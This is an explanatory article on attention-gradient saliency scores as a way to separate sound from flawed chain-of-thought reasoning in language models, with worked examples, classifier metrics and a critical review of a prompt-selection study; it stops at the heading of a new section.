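# Telling sound from flawed chain-of-thought reasoning with attention-based saliency scores

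## Attention, gradients and how a saliency score is computed

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before or along with its answer. Writing it tends to improve the answer and gives people something to inspect. The obvious way to tell good traces from bad ones is to read them, or to have a second model read them. Since about 2024, several research groups have instead measured how strongly each earlier word influenced each later one inside the model, then checked whether the pattern differs between good and bad reasoning.

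The usual measure, a saliency score, combines a language model's attention weights with their gradients. The model computes the weights whenever it processes text, and the gradients take one extra calculation. Obtaining either requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all of this work uses open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters.

### Right answers and sound steps

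*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines two senses of "good reasoning". A solution has a correct answer if its final answer matches the reference, and correct reasoning only if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Mathematics graduate students checked solutions to competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open-weight reasoning models. On 146 problems that call for an answer rather than a proof, the models got 117 right, but only 58 of those solutions had sound reasoning. For problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right and no solutions were sound.

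Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap when they labelled 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Of these, 130 had the right answer and no errors, 24 had the right answer but contained an error, and 83 had the wrong answer. About one in six right answers came from a flawed solution, compared with one in two for Guo and colleagues. The two studies used different models and subjects, and they also defined a flaw differently. Yeadon and colleagues look for the first step that commits to a false claim and accept an omitted proof, while Guo and colleagues count a logical gap or a lucky guess as a flaw.

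If researchers tuned a score on answers until it detected wrong ones perfectly, it would still catch only 83 of the 107 physics traces that contain an error and 29 of the 88 mathematics traces that do.

A similar gap appears when the task is to reason from a supplied text. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark with a label for each step, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text reach the right answer. Sometimes the model relies on a memorised fact that happens to be true, or makes a mistake and later corrects it. Conversely, *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that a trace with a wrong answer can consist largely of correct steps.

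Most studies of attention scores label reasoning by whether its final answer is correct. *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines good reasoning as reasoning that produces the right answer. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also sort by final answer when making their comparisons. Among the exceptions, *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) labels whole proofs as valid or invalid, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) labels single steps.

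Answer labels are convenient because they are easier to agree on than the first false step. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and a pair of debating language models label solutions independently. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions both labelled. Where both marked a first false step, they marked the same one only 51.4% of the time.

In this literature, a "correct trace" is usually one that ends in the right answer, and an "error trace" is one that ends in a wrong answer, regardless of how sound the steps are.

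### Attention weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates it layer by layer. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

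It works as follows. From each token's vector the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it multiplies the query of token i with the key of every token j, which gives one similarity number per token. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. The model then averages the value vectors, using the shares as weights, and passes the result on. For all tokens at once, the shares form a matrix:

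A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d is the dimension of a key vector. Dividing by √d stops the similarities from growing with d, because very large similarities would make the gradients of softmax almost vanish. The entry A(i, j) is an attention weight between 0 and 1, the share of token i's attention that goes to token j.

M is the causal mask. A model that writes from left to right must not use tokens it has not yet written, so M sets the similarity for every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as a lower triangular matrix, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Information can therefore pass from the question to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer, but not in the other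 direction.

Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned parameters. The original transformer had 8 heads in each attention layer. A small model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 attention matrices. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, the mask allows 500,500 entries in each matrix, or about 72 million weights in all. That is too many to read individually, so every method averages or selects weights.

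An attention weight determines how much of one token's value vector enters the average, but it does not show whether later layers use that contribution. The gradient is one attempt to measure this. Researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

### Loss and gradient

At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss for a given token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

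L = −log p(token, given all earlier tokens)

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. During training, the loss is computed for a token from the training text. When Yan and colleagues or Xu and colleagues analyse a reasoning trace, they compute it for the token that the model produced. The loss then measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own output, regardless of whether that output was correct. The researchers use the answer key only later, to sort the traces.

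The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention weight, ∂L/∂A(i, j), is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. A gradient of −0.9 means that raising the weight by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.009. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the gradients for all weights in all heads in one backward pass. Scoring every token of a long trace separately takes one backward pass per token, which requires a lot of computation.

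### The saliency score

Yuan and colleagues compute the score for each head in each layer as

I = |A ⊙ ∂L/∂A|

where ⊙ means that each entry of one matrix is multiplied by the matching entry of the other. The reason for multiplying is an old approximation. Call one attention weight a, hold everything else in the network fixed, and treat the loss as a function L(a). The quantity of interest is how much the loss would change if that weight were zero, that is, L(0) − L(a). Computing it exactly would take a fresh run of the model for every weight. Following the tangent line from a back to zero gives an estimate instead:

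L(0) ≈ L(a) − a · ∂L/∂a

The change is therefore about −a · ∂L/∂a, and its size, |a · ∂L/∂a|, is the saliency score. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived this in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* to find, with little computation, which parts of an image-recognition network they could delete. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the same product to the outputs of whole attention heads. They could remove up to 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT, an early transformer for language classification, without a noticeable loss of performance by deleting the lowest-scoring heads first. This is decent evidence that the product tracks importance, though for whole heads rather than single attention weights.

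The estimate is a tangent-line approximation, so it ignores curvature, and the term it leaves out grows with the square of the weight. Molchanov and colleagues drop this term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because the activation function common in image networks tends to keep it small. The second reason may not apply to softmax attention. Pruning research still uses the product. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), for example, ranks attention heads by it and handles curvature in a separate term.

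An invented example shows how large the error can get. Suppose the probability of the next token is 0.1 + 0.8a, where the attention weight a is 0.9. The saliency score is 0.88, but setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by 2.10, more than twice as much. The slope of the loss is shallow where the model is already confident, so the score understates the effect of the connection that made it confident.

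The estimate also ignores interactions between weights. If two tokens carry the same information, removing either one may change little, while removing both changes a lot. Zeroing one entry while the others stay fixed also leaves a row that sums to less than 1, which softmax never produces.

The absolute value discards the direction of the effect. Michel and colleagues found it crucial because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel when summed, and Xu and colleagues give the same reason for using it on reasoning traces. But an earlier token that made the model's next word less likely can then score as high as one that made it more likely.

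### A worked example

Suppose the model is about to write a number and, in one head, the current position attends to three earlier tokens. The weights and gradients below are invented.

| Earlier token | Attention weight | Gradient | Product | Saliency | Estimated effect of setting the weight to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.035 | loss falls by 0.035 |
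| "12" | 0.20 | −0.90 | −0.180 | 0.180 | loss rises by 0.180 |
| "each" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.040 | loss falls by 0.040 |

The first token receives 70% of the attention but has the lowest saliency of the three because it barely affects the loss. The token "12" receives less than a third as much attention but has five times the saliency. Without it, the model would have given its next word a lower probability. The token "each" slightly lowered that word's probability, but the saliency column no longer shows that its effect was negative.

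This is fairly common in real models. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) shows a BERT head that gives large attention weights to the marker between two sentences, although the gradient-based score for those connections is small. The connections that contributed most to the model's prediction that the two sentences contradict each other ran between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

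### From single entries to information flow

Researchers pool the scores in slightly different ways before they compare traces. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, add up the products across the heads of a layer, then take the absolute value. Xu and colleagues take absolute values first, then average. If one head contributes +0.1 and another −0.1, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 0.1. Wang and colleagues report that the choice made little difference in their experiments.

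The next step is to average the scores over parts of the text. The information flow from the question to the reasoning, for example, is the average score over all pairs of a question token and a reasoning token. This gives one number per layer, or one for the whole model. The average depends on the length of the text. If one of 10 pairs scores 0.18 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.018. With 100 pairs it is 0.0018, although the connection is just as strong.

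### Where the score comes from

To address the curvature problem, Hao and colleagues scale all the attention weights in a layer up from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, compute the gradients at each step, and multiply each weight's average gradient by its actual value. In the one-weight example above, averaging over enough steps would recover the true change of 2.10. Their version also differs from the later saliency score in that it uses the model's output instead of the loss and keeps the sign.

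They tested the integrated score by deleting heads from BERT. Removing the two highest-scoring heads in every layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy, while ranking heads by average attention was much worse at identifying the important ones. The integrated score and the simpler product of Michel and colleagues were broadly competitive for pruning, but with only 10% of heads left on one three-way classification task, the model kept about 60% accuracy under the integrated score and about 40% under the simple product. Later work on reasoning traces mostly used the simple product, which needs one backward pass instead of 20.

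The idea of information flow between parts of a prompt comes from Wang and colleagues. They studied in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples, such as film reviews each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a new case. In GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, saliency scores indicated that information flowed mainly from the text of the examples into the label words in the early layers, and from the label words to the position where the model gives its answer in the later layers. Stronger evidence for this pattern came from blocking attention. When they blocked attention into the label words in the first five layers, the model's predictions changed markedly. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking attention into other words, had little effect.

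Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, applied gradient saliency to chain-of-thought prompts. They scored each earlier token, rather than the attention weights, by taking the gradient of the model's prediction for the answer token with respect to that token's vector. They tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on 50 questions from each of four datasets, and marked the relevant words in each question by hand. Chain-of-thought prompts lowered the scores of the relevant words on all four datasets, although the researchers had expected the scores to rise. But the scores varied less when the researchers reworded the questions and across 20 repeated runs of the same question.

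Wu and colleagues suspect that the scores shrink because a longer prompt spreads the gradient over more tokens. This may also explain some of the scores' steadiness, since smaller scores vary less in absolute terms. The model's poor reasoning is a more basic limit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 1 of 50 questions without a chain of thought and 2 of 50 with one. The study shows that this kind of prompt changes the scores, but with so few right answers it could not show whether the scores separate good reasoning from bad. Later studies took up that question.

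### From a score to a classifier

The simplest way to classify scored traces is to set a threshold and call a trace good if its score lies on one side of it. Noël chooses the metric, layer, direction and threshold using a small set of labelled examples, a step known as calibration. The classifier learns to predict whatever those labels record, whether right answers or valid proofs.

A classifier can flag a sound trace or miss a flawed one, and the names for these mistakes depend on which class counts as positive. When the aim is to catch bad reasoning, flawed traces are the positives, as they are for Zhao and colleagues. A false positive is then a sound trace that the classifier flags, and the true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of flawed traces that it catches. Moving the threshold to catch more flawed traces also tends to flag more sound ones, so a single accuracy figure is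 a poor guide to how the score would do at another threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three flawed traces score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four good ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the flawed trace scores higher in ten of the twelve flawed-good pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. What an AUROC means depends on the positive class. Wang and colleagues report values close to 0.8 for attention to label words in later layers, but those weights predicted which label the model would choose, whether or not it was correct.

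A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless. The false positive rate at 95% detection is a stricter test. It is the share of sound cases a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the flawed ones. On GSM8K, the classifier of Zhao and colleagues has an AUROC of 70.17% but a false positive rate of 79.61% at that setting, so catching nearly all the wrong steps means also flagging about four in five correct ones.

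Rare errors make this worse. In a set of logic problems from the same study, only 0.2% of steps were wrong, and a classifier set to catch 95% of them also flagged 79.17% of the correct steps. Among 100,000 such steps, it would catch 190 of the 200 wrong ones and raise about 79,000 false alarms.

Some studies instead report Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as large, but a detector needs a higher value to separate the groups well. The accuracy column shows this for two bell curves of equal width, assuming equal numbers of good and flawed traces and the best possible threshold.

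| Cohen's d | AUROC | Best accuracy with one threshold | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 66% | 80% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 84% | 36% |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 93% | 9% |

Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, but the GSM8K result of Zhao and colleagues is very close to the second row. The difference between correct and error traces can be "large" in the statistical sense even when a classifier gets a third of them wrong.

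## Choosing a prompt for each question by its saliency scores

In September 2024, Yuan and colleagues made the first full attempt to separate good reasoning from bad with saliency scores. "Good" here still means only that the reasoning reaches the right answer. A model's accuracy depends on how the user asks it to reason, and the best wording differs from question to question. They wanted a program to detect poor reasoning from the scores, without the answer key, so that it could discard that attempt and try another wording.

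### Nine ways to ask for reasoning

Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that adding "Let's think step by step" after a question can be enough to make a large model write out its reasoning. The OpenAI model text-davinci-002 solved 10.4% of GSM8K problems without such a sentence and 40.7% with this one. Researchers call this method zero-shot chain of thought because the input contains no worked examples. Yuan and colleagues use "prompt" to mean only the added sentence, and treat the question as a separate part of the input.

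The standard prompt, "Let's think step by step", does not always help. In one GSM8K problem, a plan covers five phones, and the main phone costs $20, twice as much as each additional one. With the standard prompt, the model correctly calculated that each additional phone costs $10, but it counted five additional phones instead of four and answered $70. With "Don't think. Just feel.", it gave the correct answer, $60.

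Yuan and colleagues used nine prompts. Six are instructive, in the terminology of Kojima and colleagues:

- "Let's think step by step."
- "First,"
- "The answer is after the proof."
- "Before we dive into the answer,"
- "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."
- "Let's think about this logically."

The prompt "It's a beautiful day." is irrelevant, and the last two, "Don't think. Just feel." and "By the fact that the earth is round,", are misleading. Accuracy on GSM8K with Meta's open-weight model LLaMA-3-8B ranged from 12.05% for the earth prompt to 64.52% for "Let's think step by step". The best prompt for Alibaba's Qwen-14B on the same problems was "The answer is after the proof."

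### Three flows, measured where the answer appears

The text has three parts in a fixed order: the question, the prompt and the reasoning. Since information can only move forward, there are three flows between them, from question to prompt, from question to reasoning, and from prompt to reasoning. Yuan and colleagues average the saliency scores separately for each flow. For question to prompt, in one head of one layer, the average is

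I_qp = (1 / |C_qp|) · Σ I(i, j), summed over all pairs (i, j) in C_qp

where C_qp is the set of pairs made of one question token and one prompt token. A question of 60 tokens and a prompt of 7 give 420 pairs. The other two flows, I_qr and I_pr, follow the same formula with different start and end points.

The gradient requires a loss, so Yuan and colleagues had to decide which output token should supply it. Work on in-context learning had used the last token, but in a chain of thought the answer does not always come last, and models differ in how much they write after it. The researchers therefore use regular expressions to search the text, as the model generates it, for "the answer is" followed by a number, a letter, or yes or no. As soon as they find a match, they stop the model and compute the scores at that step. This keeps the computation modest because each trace needs only one backward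 pass.

It also makes the method depend on phrasing. Kojima and colleagues had instead fed the finished reasoning back to the model with a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and taken the first number in the output, which nearly always gave them something to grade. With the later patterns, a model that ends on "so she pays $60 in total" may have solved the problem without producing a recognisable answer.

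### Fifty good cases and fifty bad ones

Yuan and colleagues began by plotting the scores for two pairs of GSM8K traces from Qwen-14B, one pair under the prompt "Let's think step by step" and the other under "Don't think. Just feel." In the good traces, the plots showed clear connections from the question to the prompt, and from both to the reasoning tokens, especially those near the answer. These connections were faint in the bad traces.

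They then sampled 50 good and 50 bad cases at random and averaged each flow over all layers and heads. All three averages were higher for the good cases. They concluded that the three flows are strong when a prompt leads to correct reasoning, and that when it does not, information from the question usually fails to reach the prompt, or too little information from either reaches the reasoning.

A difference in means is weak support for a conclusion about individual traces. The comparison includes no standard deviations or measure of overlap, so readers cannot calculate Cohen's d or an AUROC from it. The difference may also reflect the prompts as much as the quality of the reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen-14B was right 58% of the time with "Let's think step by step" and 26.25% of the time with "Don't think. Just feel." If the 100 cases were sampled evenly from all traces under those two prompts, about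 69% of the good cases but only 36% of the bad ones would have had the step-by-step prompt. Any saliency difference caused by the wording of the prompts, or by the length of the reasoning they elicit, would then look like a difference between good and bad reasoning. Yuan and colleagues do not report how the sample was divided between prompts.

### Layers and heads

Qwen-14B has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each. When the prompt is good, the question-to-prompt flow peaks sharply in the early layers, and the prompt-to-reasoning flow rises slightly towards the later layers. The question-to-reasoning flow stays low and fairly even through most layers for both good and bad prompts. Yuan and colleagues interpret this to mean that information about the question's meaning first flows into the prompt tokens, and the reasoning then draws on the question both directly and through the prompt. They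 found a similar pattern for LLaMA-2-13B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

Part of the early peak probably comes from how saliency is measured. If the loss covers only the answer token, attention from prompt tokens to question tokens can affect the loss only through later layers. In the last layer, the gradient for those attention weights is therefore exactly zero, so question-to-prompt saliency has to vanish there whatever the quality of the reasoning. This cannot explain why the peak is higher for good prompts, but it weakens the case for a distinct early stage of understanding the question.

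The scales are also puzzling. In the 100-case comparison, the averages over all layers are around 0.00001, but the axes of the layer plots have maximums between 0.005 and 0.014. A single layer at 0.005 would raise a 40-layer average to at least 0.000125, about ten times the reported averages. The layer plots may show unusual cases, or the researchers may have normalised them differently.

The findings on heads are less useful. Heat maps of single cases show that the flows are spread unevenly over the heads, as one would expect. Yuan and colleagues also locate much of the question's flow in early layers in heads at the "front of the middle and end" of the numbering. Specific heads may well matter in a specific model, but their positions can't be used to predict which heads matter in another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping head 3 with head 30, along with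 their parameters, would leave the model's outputs unchanged.

### Related comparisons in later work

Two later studies compared similar flows for right and wrong answers, and one of them found the opposite direction for prompts.

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B on 500 multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in a short text. The model picked an option without writing out any reasoning. When it picked wrongly, less saliency ran from the question to the chosen option. For questions about what caused an event, this flow was 0.2508 for right answers and 0.2163 for wrong ones. It was also lower for wrong answers to questions about interventions and about hypothetical changes to the past. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues that a weak connection to the question goes with errors. The result may be slightly cleaner than theirs,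 because the five flows that Li and colleagues report add up to 1 in each column of their results. They appear to be shares of a total, in which case a general drop in all gradients could not have produced the gap. However, the flow from the chosen option to the final token was stronger for wrong answers on all three question types.

*Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examines soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that are adjusted directly in training and don't correspond to words. The paper shares several authors with the study of the nine prompts, and it again compares 50 right and 50 wrong cases. It measures how much the second half of the reasoning drew on the soft prompt in the last layer, and finds that this was higher in the wrong cases.

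The two results can both be true, because a soft prompt comes before the question and is not a readable sentence, and Fan and colleagues looked only at the last layer and the later reasoning. They argue that a prompt should help the model start and then have less influence than the question and the steps already written. This is still hard to reconcile with the layer plots of Yuan and colleagues, in which good prompts had the stronger flow into the reasoning in later layers. Each group says its finding matches how people think, but the findings point in opposite directions, so the claimed match is weak evidence for either.

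### One score from three flows

To choose between prompts, Yuan and colleagues combine the three flows into one number for each trace:

S = (1 / (|L| · |H|)) · Σ (λ₁ · I_qp + λ₂ · I_qr + λ₃ · I_pr), summed over the selected layers L and heads H

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ add up to 1 and set how much each flow counts. A higher S is supposed to mean better reasoning.

The paper omits the weights and the selected layers and heads, and both affect the outcome. Suppose the three flows in a trace are 8, 5 and 4 millionths. Equal weights give an S of 5.67 millionths, while weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 give 5.2 millionths. Of these two scores, only the first would pass the cut-off of 5.5 millionths that the researchers used for LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K. Another group would have to guess these settings to reproduce the score, and the researchers had not released their code when the paper appeared.

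The first of two methods that use S, sequential substitution, tries the prompts one at a time in the order listed above. The model answers the question with the first prompt, and if S exceeds a threshold, the program keeps that answer. Otherwise it moves on to the next prompt, until one passes or the list runs out. The paper doesn't specify which answer to use if none passes. The threshold depends on the model and the dataset.

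The second method, majority vote, needs no threshold. The model answers the question with all nine prompts, the program keeps the three traces with the highest S, and the most common answer among them becomes the final answer. The description also lacks a rule for cases where the three traces give three different answers.

The threshold rule is closer to a classifier of reasoning than the vote is, because it accepts or rejects each trace on its own score. The vote only ranks traces for the same question against each other, so it is less sensitive to anything that raises or lowers all scores for a question, such as the question's length.

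### The threshold on GSM8K

Yuan and colleagues report LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K at five thresholds. The best single prompt, "Let's think step by step", reaches 64.52% when used alone, or 851 of the 1,319 test problems.

| Threshold (millionths) | Accuracy | Problems solved | Compared with the best single prompt (851) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 62.40% | 823 | −28 |
| 5.0 | 64.67% | 853 | +2 |
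| 5.5 | 65.36% | 862 | +11 |
| 6.0 | 62.77% | 828 | −23 |
| 7.0 | 59.82% | 789 | −62 |

The best threshold gains 0.84 percentage points, or about 11 problems. The first prompt alone had left 468 unsolved.

A gain of 0.84 points is well within sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool, so a model's accuracy on them is an estimate with a standard error. For accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.6452 and n = 1,319, it is 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61.9% to 67.1%.

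This comparison is a little too harsh, because both accuracies come from the same problems. Miller recommends a paired analysis for such cases, which looks at the difference problem by problem. This requires knowing how many problems went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, but Yuan and colleagues give only the totals. A net gain of 11 would be significant at the 95% level if no more than 31 problems changed in all, for example if 21 became right and 10 became wrong. So few changes seem unlikely, since raising the threshold from 5.5 to 6.0 changed the total by 34.

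It is also unclear which data the researchers used to choose the threshold. They write that they search for it on training data, which would be sound. But they also write that they tried different thresholds and show the best performance, and the best accuracy in the sweep, 65.36%, matches their main result. The sweep appears to show test results, because four of its five accuracies correspond exactly to whole numbers of problems out of 1,319, the size of the test set, and the fifth is off by a hundredth of a point. The researchers may have chosen the threshold on training data and run the sweep afterwards. If they picked the best of five on the test set, luck accounts for some of the 11 problems.

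At a threshold of zero every trace passes, so the program would always keep the first prompt and solve 851 problems. The lowest threshold in the sweep, 4.0 millionths, rejects only the traces with the very lowest scores. Replacing these traces reduced the number of solved problems by a net 28, even though they would be the ones most worth replacing if low scores marked bad reasoning. The program must therefore have replaced at least 28 right answers with wrong ones, assuming that the sweep used the default order of prompts. A possible reason is that long texts have low average scores, so some of the rejected traces may simply have been long.

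### Results across models and tasks

Yuan and colleagues ran both rules on six datasets: GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, SVAMP (one-step arithmetic problems), Causal Judgement (yes/no questions about who or what caused an event), Tracking Shuffled Objects (following five objects through a series of swaps) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). For each dataset, the table compares the rules with whichever of the nine prompts did best.

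| Dataset | Model | Best single prompt | Threshold rule | Vote of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaMA-3-8B | 64.52% | 65.36% | 66.34% |
| GSM8K | Qwen-14B | 60.50% | 61.57% | 62.81% |
| SVAMP | LLaMA-3-8B | 76.00% | 75.33% | 77.33% |
| SVAMP | Qwen-14B | 72.00% | 71.67% | 73.33% |
| Causal Judgement | LLaMA-3-8B | 16.04% | 16.57% | 19.25% |
| Causal Judgement | Qwen-14B | 28.34% | 26.74% | 29.95% |
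| Shuffled Objects | LLaMA-3-8B | 40.00% | 38.80% | 42.40% |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen-14B | 23.20% | 24.00% | 25.60% |
| CommonsenseQA | LLaMA-3-8B | 64.95% | 65.68% | 68.39% |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen-14B | 63.23% | 64.37% | 65.68% |
| MMLU | LLaMA-3-8B | 56.67% | 56.49% | 59.65% |
| MMLU | Qwen-14B | 76.84% | 77.07% | 78.95% |

The threshold rule wins in 7 of the 12 rows, and its average gain is 0.1 points. The vote wins in all 12, by 1.3 to 3.4 points and 2.3 on average.

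The best single prompt is a strict baseline, because nobody knows in advance which of the nine it will be. The threshold rule works quite well for avoiding a bad prompt. It does better than always using "Let's think step by step" in 11 of the 12 rows, sometimes by a wide margin. On MMLU, for example, Qwen-14B gets 42.48% with that prompt and 77.07% with the rule.

The results for LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, are weaker. The threshold rule beats the best single prompt on two of six datasets, and the vote does so on five. On GSM8K, both rules score below the single prompt "First,", which gets 32.90%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model's irregular answer formats are the cause. The two rules' accuracies on SVAMP, 45.36% and 47.15%, are also hard to interpret because, unlike the single-prompt accuracies, they don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 300.

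For LLaMA-3-70B, its largest model, the study reports only the vote. The vote beats the best single prompt on all six datasets, but by an average of only 1.2 points, about half the gain for the smaller models. Across all four models, the vote wins 23 of 24 comparisons and the threshold rule wins 9 of 18. Many of the individual gains are too small to mean much. On SVAMP, for example, the vote's advantage of 1.33 points is 4 problems out of 300. The consistency of the gains is better evidence than their size, although the 24 comparisons are not independent because they share prompts and settings.

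### What the rules cost

On SVAMP, LLaMA-3-8B took 2,657 seconds with the best single prompt and 4,751 seconds with the threshold rule and all nine prompts, about 1.8 times as long. The order of the prompts affects both accuracy and time. A list of five prompts beginning with the sentence about the earth took 3,870 seconds and reached 63.66% accuracy. Another list of five, beginning with "Let's think about this logically.", the best prompt on this dataset, took 5,216 seconds and reached 76.66%.

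The vote always needs nine complete answers and nine sets of scores. On Tracking Shuffled Objects, it was the slowest of the methods compared, which included Self-Discover, where the model first builds a reasoning plan for the task. Yuan and colleagues present the two rules as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

The timing results list the threshold rule with nine prompts at 77.33% on SVAMP, but the main results give 75.33% for the same model, dataset and rule. The higher figure matches the vote's, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. If 77.33% is right, the threshold rule wins 8 of the 12 rows instead of 7.

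### From higher accuracy to a claim about reasoning

Yuan and colleagues conclude from these gains that their method can differentiate good and bad reasoning. That claim goes beyond the gains themselves, and final accuracy tests it only indirectly. Accuracy stays the same if the program rejects a right answer and the next prompt also gives the right answer, or if it rejects a wrong answer and every other prompt is wrong too. A vote can also raise accuracy whether or not the score works, because right answers tend to agree with each other more often than wrong ones do.

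The vote requires a score for every prompt on every problem, which gives 11,871 scored traces per model on GSM8K alone, each with an answer known to be right or wrong. The researchers could have used these traces to test the scores directly by calculating an AUROC, both overall and for each prompt, but they report neither.

The closest substitute is a small experiment on how many traces to include in the vote. When only the highest-scoring trace counts, the result depends entirely on the score. The table compares that result for LLaMA-3-8B with the average of the nine prompts, which is the expected result of choosing a prompt at random.

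| Dataset | Random prompt | Highest score only | Best single prompt | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.4% | 52.98% | 56.67% | 59.65% | 55.96% |
| Causal Judgement | 8.4% | 15.51% | 16.04% | 19.25% | 18.72% |
| Shuffled Objects | 22.8% | 36.80% | 40.00% | 42.40% | 40.00% |

The score is informative, since the highest-scoring trace is right far more often than a random one. But that trace is still right less often than the best fixed prompt on all three datasets, and the method beats that prompt only when three traces vote. Yuan and colleagues also chose three voters because that number gave the best results, using the same figures they report as their main results. They did not include a control in which three good prompts vote without any scores.

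Beating a random choice does not require judging individual traces either, since it would be enough for sensible prompts to generally score higher than silly ones. Some of the results fit this reading. Adding the two misleading prompts to the six instructive ones barely changes the vote's accuracy on GSM8K, from 65.05% to 64.90% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 61.18% to 61.41% for Qwen-14B. The score seems to filter out the misleading prompts there, but it fails to do so for LLaMA-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy drops from 67.57% to 52.17%.

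The SVAMP run that began with the sentence about the earth is better evidence for the threshold rule. That prompt alone gets 39.67%, and the best of the five in that list gets 62.00%, but the rule reached 63.66%, so it must have rejected many wrong answers.

It is less certain why those answers were wrong. Causal Judgement has yes/no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right, but LLaMA-3-8B scores between 2.14% and 16.04%, depending on the prompt. It would be surprising if bad reasoning caused scores this low, since reversing the answers would make most of them right. More likely, though this is an inference, most of the answers did not match the patterns and were counted as wrong. Answer extraction can change scores a lot. When Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 without a chain of thought on StrategyQA, another set of yes/no questions, it scored 12.7% with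 one answer-extraction prompt and 54.3% with another.

The results of plain majority voting, which Yuan and colleagues use as a baseline, suggest the same thing. With Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the nine prompts produce an average of 4.2 right answers per problem, but the majority vote is right on only 28.22% of problems. Even if all nine prompts were right on every problem the vote got right, the remaining problems would still have averaged more than two right answers each. Wrong numbers that differed from one another would be unlikely to outvote the right answers that often, but attempts with no recognisable answer could, if the program treated them all as the same answer.

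If so, an unknown share of the traces this study counts as "bad reasoning" were flawed only in their phrasing. The score might then measure whether the model stated its answer in the expected form, particularly since the program computes the score where that form appears. This would also explain part of the vote's large lead over plain majority voting.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not precisely locate some irregular answers, which may affect the accuracy and generality of their analysis. They add that other models may show different patterns, and that information flow cannot be the only explanation of how zero-shot reasoning works.

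## Finding distracting words in worked examples

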